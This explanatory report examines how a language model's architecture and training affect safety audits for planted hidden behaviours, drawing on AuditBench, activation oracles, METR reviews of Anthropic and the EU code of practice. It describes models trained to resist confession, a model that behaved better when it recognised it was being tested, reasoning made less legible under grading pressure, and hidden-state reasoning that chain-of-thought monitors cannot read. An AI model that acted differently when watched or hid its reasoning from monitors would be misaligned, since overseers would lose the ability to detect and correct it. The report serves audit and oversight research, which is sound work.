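On the easiest group, success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with white-box tools. In one case, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. On both groups trained with KTO, the white-box tools made the agent slightly less successful. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the audited model's internals. The most effective version reached 58.0% over all models, compared with 35.5%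 for chat alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured how strongly each model showed its behaviour but did not equalize that strength across models, so some audits may have been easier because the behaviour was stronger. The document-trained models also confessed more readily. Training against confession is designed to make an audit harder, so the effect of KTO does not necessarily mean that the behaviour became less visible inside the model.

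The two studies agree that a tool that works on model organisms made one way may fail on those made another way, and both recommend testing tools on several kinds. They disagree on which kind is hardest to audit. In AuditBench, models trained on documents were consistently easier to audit than models trained on transcripts, while in the matched comparison the order depended on the behaviour. The studies differ too much in model size, behaviours and tools to tell whether matching explains the disagreement.

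### What the detection scores measure

A detection score depends on the tool as well as the model. In the matched comparison, an oracle's success often differed greatly between two layers of the same model, with no clear pattern. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that can miss information about particular concepts even when it is present in the states they receive. High scores can also mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the text behind the states and answer from that text (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). The matched comparison largely avoids this problem because its oracles received states from prompts unrelated to the behaviour.

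Those unrelated prompts are also a limitation because a circuit that makes a model mention submarines may be active only when the conversation turns to war, and would then be undetectable in a request for a bedtime story. An additional test with sparse autoencoders on the Gemma models supports this. Only one of twelve models scored above the noise level on unrelated prompts, but all five submarine models did so on military prompts that did not mention submarines.

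A low score is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour has no localizable mechanism, for the same reasons as a failed circuit search. A high score does not establish that there is one, because a constant bias towards a subject can be easy to read even if it isn't the computation that produces the behaviour. None of these studies searched for circuits. The matched models would suit such a search, because researchers know what triggers each behaviour and could check whether the harder-to-read models also need larger circuits.

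The matched models have only about a billion parameters, and their behaviours are harmless and need no planning or concealment. AuditBench shows that training also affects audits of a 70-billion-parameter model with more serious behaviours, but its developers also planted those behaviours deliberately. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours acquired earlier in training to be even harder to detect, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learns. They changed only the preference-training stage, so this prediction remains untested.

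## Should safety audits depend on a model's architecture and training?

An auditor can find a hidden behaviour in one model and miss the same behaviour in another because developers trained the two differently. Knowing how a model was built and trained could therefore change an audit in three ways:

- Auditors could interpret results in light of the design, giving a clean result less weight in models where their tools often miss planted behaviours.
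- Auditors could choose methods to suit the design.
- Developers could choose designs that suit auditors, or regulators could require them to.

The proposal about interpreting results is mostly an inference from the experiments on model organisms, though Szablewski and colleagues and the AuditBench team come close to making it when they recommend testing audit tools on several kinds of organism. The proposal to choose audit methods according to a model's design has more explicit support. Seet and colleagues point out that mechanistic interpretability techniques depend on a model's architecture and do not carry over between types of model. They also conclude from this that developers should make localisation a design constraint.

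### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the remaining probability is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

where p is the starting probability and d is the share of real cases that the method detects.

| Detection rate | Probability that the behaviour is present after a clean result |
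|---|---|
| 16.3% | 8.5% |
| 41.1% | 6.1% |
| 91% | 1.0% |

The two lower rates are for activation oracles on student models and on directly trained models. They are only illustrative, because the models had about a billion parameters and harmless planted behaviours. After a clean result, an auditor who assumed the higher of these two rates when the lower one applied would report a 6.1% chance that the behaviour was present, instead of 8.5%. The error is small because neither rate is high enough for a clean result to mean much. It grows as methods improve. If a method detected 95% of cases in one kind of model and 40% in another, the chance remaining after a clean result would be 0.6% in the first and about 6% in the second.

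If the method also raised an alarm on 20% of harmless models, the figures would rise from 6.1% to 7.6% and from 8.5% to 10.4%. The 10.4% is higher than the 10% the auditor started with because, in that case, the method would flag harmless models more often than harmful ones.

### What such an audit would need

No published standard sets out how to adapt a safety audit to a model's architecture and training, but the experiments suggest that the auditor would need to know the architecture and the stages of training, and have copies of the model from before the later stages. The logit lens easily detected the submarine behaviour when an earlier version was available for comparison, but barely detected it without one.

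The auditor would also need positive controls, which are model organisms made from the model under audit. A detection rate may not apply if it was measured on a different architecture or on behaviours planted by brief, narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces. The best controls, which usually only the developer can make, would acquire the behaviour during the developer's own training stages, as in the integrated models of Szablewski and colleagues.

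Training enough positive controls to support a strong claim takes a lot of compute. To show with 95% confidence that a method detects at least 91% of planted behaviours, an auditor would have to test 32 independently trained models and find the planted behaviour in every one. Low-rank adapters would reduce the compute needed, but the auditor would then have to show that behaviours planted this way are as hard to find as others.

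Planting each behaviour at several strengths would give a detection limit. For example, an auditor might find that a method reliably detects a bias that affects 20% of answers but not one that affects 2%. An auditor who finds nothing could then state which behaviours that result rules out and which it does not.

Finally, auditors would have to repeat the audit and its positive controls after further training. Fine-tuning can move circuits, and the readable error signal in one Pythia model faded during training, so a tool that worked on an earlier version may work less well on a later one.

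### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act places special obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers can meet the safety obligations. Developers can choose whether to sign it. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

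The code already covers part of what an architecture-aware audit would need:

| Need | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of architecture and training, and a detailed description of the architecture on request |
| Internal access | Give evaluators adequate access, including internal states, gradients and reasoning text "as appropriate" |
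| Positive controls | Use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, of which model organisms are one listed example |
| Detection limit | Show that evaluations are rigorous, for example by measuring statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) |
| Repetition | Update their report when further training materially changes the model, and usually every six months for their most capable models |

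Planting behaviours and measuring detection rates appear only as examples, so a signatory could do neither and still comply with a much weaker audit. But Samwald and colleagues do recognise that training can interfere with detection. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safety measures, such as when training on undesirable behaviour makes later instances of it harder to identify.

Architecture also affects whether a model needs an outside evaluation. A signatory can skip one if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, there must be no known difference in architecture or other characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. That condition does not clearly cover a change that leaves the risk the same but makes the evaluation methods less sensitive. Such a change would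 weaken the evidence carried over from the reference model.

### What auditors get in practice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already uses facts about training in its safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about, partly because the specific processes used to train them were somewhat unlikely to produce it. The argument also rests on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes and an alignment assessment. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

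METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In terms of the worked example, they doubted that the detection rate was high enough for a clean result to be strong evidence against misalignment.

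Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its evidence but not run their own white-box audit. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

About two weeks later, METR reported on a different question, with much more access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Details of architecture and training seem likely to help them too, so auditors may see those details under confidentiality agreements while everyone else has to trust the auditors' interpretation.

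Time and depth of access are also limited. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model and read its reasoning for ten business days, and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR was making a preliminary assessment of research ability, which needs less time than a search for hidden behaviour. Still, its access resembled what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) described in March 2025, when most outside assessors could see only a model's inputs and outputs.

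Developers can go further with their own models. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare versions of the model from different points in training. Some of the features that grew most between versions related to whether a situation was fake or suspicious. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. This would have been hard to show with behavioural tests alone. The comparison required access to the model's internals and to an earlier version, which outside auditors often lack.

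### Models that reason in hidden states

Auditors currently learn a good deal from a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. A change in architecture could remove this source of information altogether.

A transformer has to write down a result from its late layers and read it back before it can use that result in further steps, as some vision-language models did to overcome the two-hop problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this makes reasoning text useful for oversight, because when a task needs many steps in sequence, some of the reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. On easier tasks the model may still reason in writing, but the architecture doesn't require it.

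A model that reasons in hidden states avoids this bottleneck:

written reasoning: next input = embedding of the chosen token

hidden reasoning: next input = the model's own final vector

One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits. A model that passed such vectors from step to step would not use all of that capacity, but it could pass far more information than it could with tokens, and there would be no pressure to express that information in words.

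Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 this way in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model solved 97% of a set of logic puzzles, compared with 77.5% for a version that reasoned in writing, but did worse on school mathematics (34% against 43%). These results may give developers a reason to adopt the design for some tasks.

An auditor with white-box access could still examine a model with hidden reasoning by applying probes, patching or activation oracles to its vectors. But these tools are less reliable than reading written reasoning, and an auditor who can only query the model could not use them at all. Under the EU code, a developer gives independent evaluators access to a released model's reasoning text "if available", but if the model produces none, the code does not entitle them to its internal states instead.

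Training can also make written reasoning less informative without changing the architecture. If a model's reward depends on how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer reflects how it reached the answer. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the company's disclosures that it exposed reasoning text to grading pressure "quite a lot".

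Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and to consider the results when choosing training methods and architectures. By late 2026, practice matched this recommendation only partly. In September, METR could still read the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.1, a leading model. The EU code requires signatories to report information that bears on whether safety measures work, and lists less legible reasoning as an example, but it does not forbid developers from making reasoning less legible.

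### Localisation as a design constraint

Seet and colleagues make the most general argument for building models that can be audited. They start from simpler kinds of machine learning. A generalised additive model, for instance, predicts an outcome with a separate function for each input feature:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

When each feature has its own function, readers can see what the feature contributes by looking at that function. This becomes harder when features interact, as when a drug is harmful only in combination with another, because each interaction might need its own term. With 20 features, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Decision trees are similarly readable because each branch tests only one feature.

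These localised models often do as well as neural networks on tabular data, and boosted decision trees generally do better. They fall behind on images and language, where the useful features are not given in advance. Seet and colleagues suggest that training for an ideal model would penalise every complicated interaction, so that the model used one only when the gain in accuracy justified the loss of clarity. They concede that searching for such a model would be extremely inefficient on present hardware.

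One proposed solution is different hardware. Graphics processors exchange huge amounts of data quickly, which makes densely connected networks practical to train. If communication between parts were slower and carried less data, as in the brain, designers would have to keep more computation local and make each part more capable.

A weakness in the argument is that a more capable node, which does the work of many neurons, could be as hard to understand as the neurons it replaced. Auditors would know where the computation happens but not how it works. The brain is a doubtful precedent for the same reason. Seet and colleagues accept that the brain is not readable in the way they want, and attribute this to a mismatch between what biological neurons compute and the functions people use in mathematics.

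The hardware is also far from ready. Analogue electronics exist, but Seet and colleagues think they would give designers little reason to build more localised models. Molecular mechanical devices are more promising in theory, but nobody can yet manufacture them practically. Seet and colleagues do not expect companies to give up performance for interpretability alone. They suggest that localised hardware would also have to save energy, so that governments could encourage the switch with measures such as taxes on data centres that use a lot of energy.

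In the meantime, developers can impose localisation on ordinary hardware with methods such as gradient routing and sparse adapters. These methods help more with behaviours the developer has anticipated than with unexpected ones, and finding unexpected behaviours is the main reason for an audit.

### The case for judging models by behaviour

Behavioural tests work on any architecture, and at present they often work better than methods that inspect a model's internals. In AuditBench, the most successful tools needed no internal access to the audited model. An auditor who relies on behavioural tests does not have to develop new methods whenever a company changes its model's design.

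Yet an auditor needs to know what a model was trained on to interpret even a purely behavioural result. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Behavioural tests can also miss a behaviour whose trigger nobody thinks to try, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

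Rules about design face more serious objections. A rule written around attention heads might make little sense for whatever replaces the transformer. Readable designs can also require more compute or perform worse. The weight-sparse models need at least 100 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Steerling-8B's named concepts reduced its performance only slightly, but they explain only the last step of its computation.

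The evidence is also too limited to say which designs a rule should favour. Most of it comes from small models and tasks such as choosing a pronoun or closing a bracket. Even where architecture seems to matter, an architecture's name predicts little. A list of approved architectures would not have distinguished Mistral 7B from Llama 3.1 8B, although their observability differs greatly.

Cotra thinks it is too early even to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence first, so that other scientists can judge it and work towards shared standards. It would be useful for that evidence to include detection rates on planted behaviours, along with each model's architecture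 and training.

If regulators eventually require auditable models, they could base the requirement on those rates. A developer would have to show that auditors can find planted behaviours of a stated strength at a stated rate, whatever the model's design. A company that moved to hidden reasoning could still pass if it also supplied tools that worked on the hidden states. The EU code already leans towards judging results over methods, since Samwald and colleagues want regulators to recognise alternative approaches that achieve equal or better safety. However, planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, so a developer could meet the standard with a model whose real problems auditors would miss.
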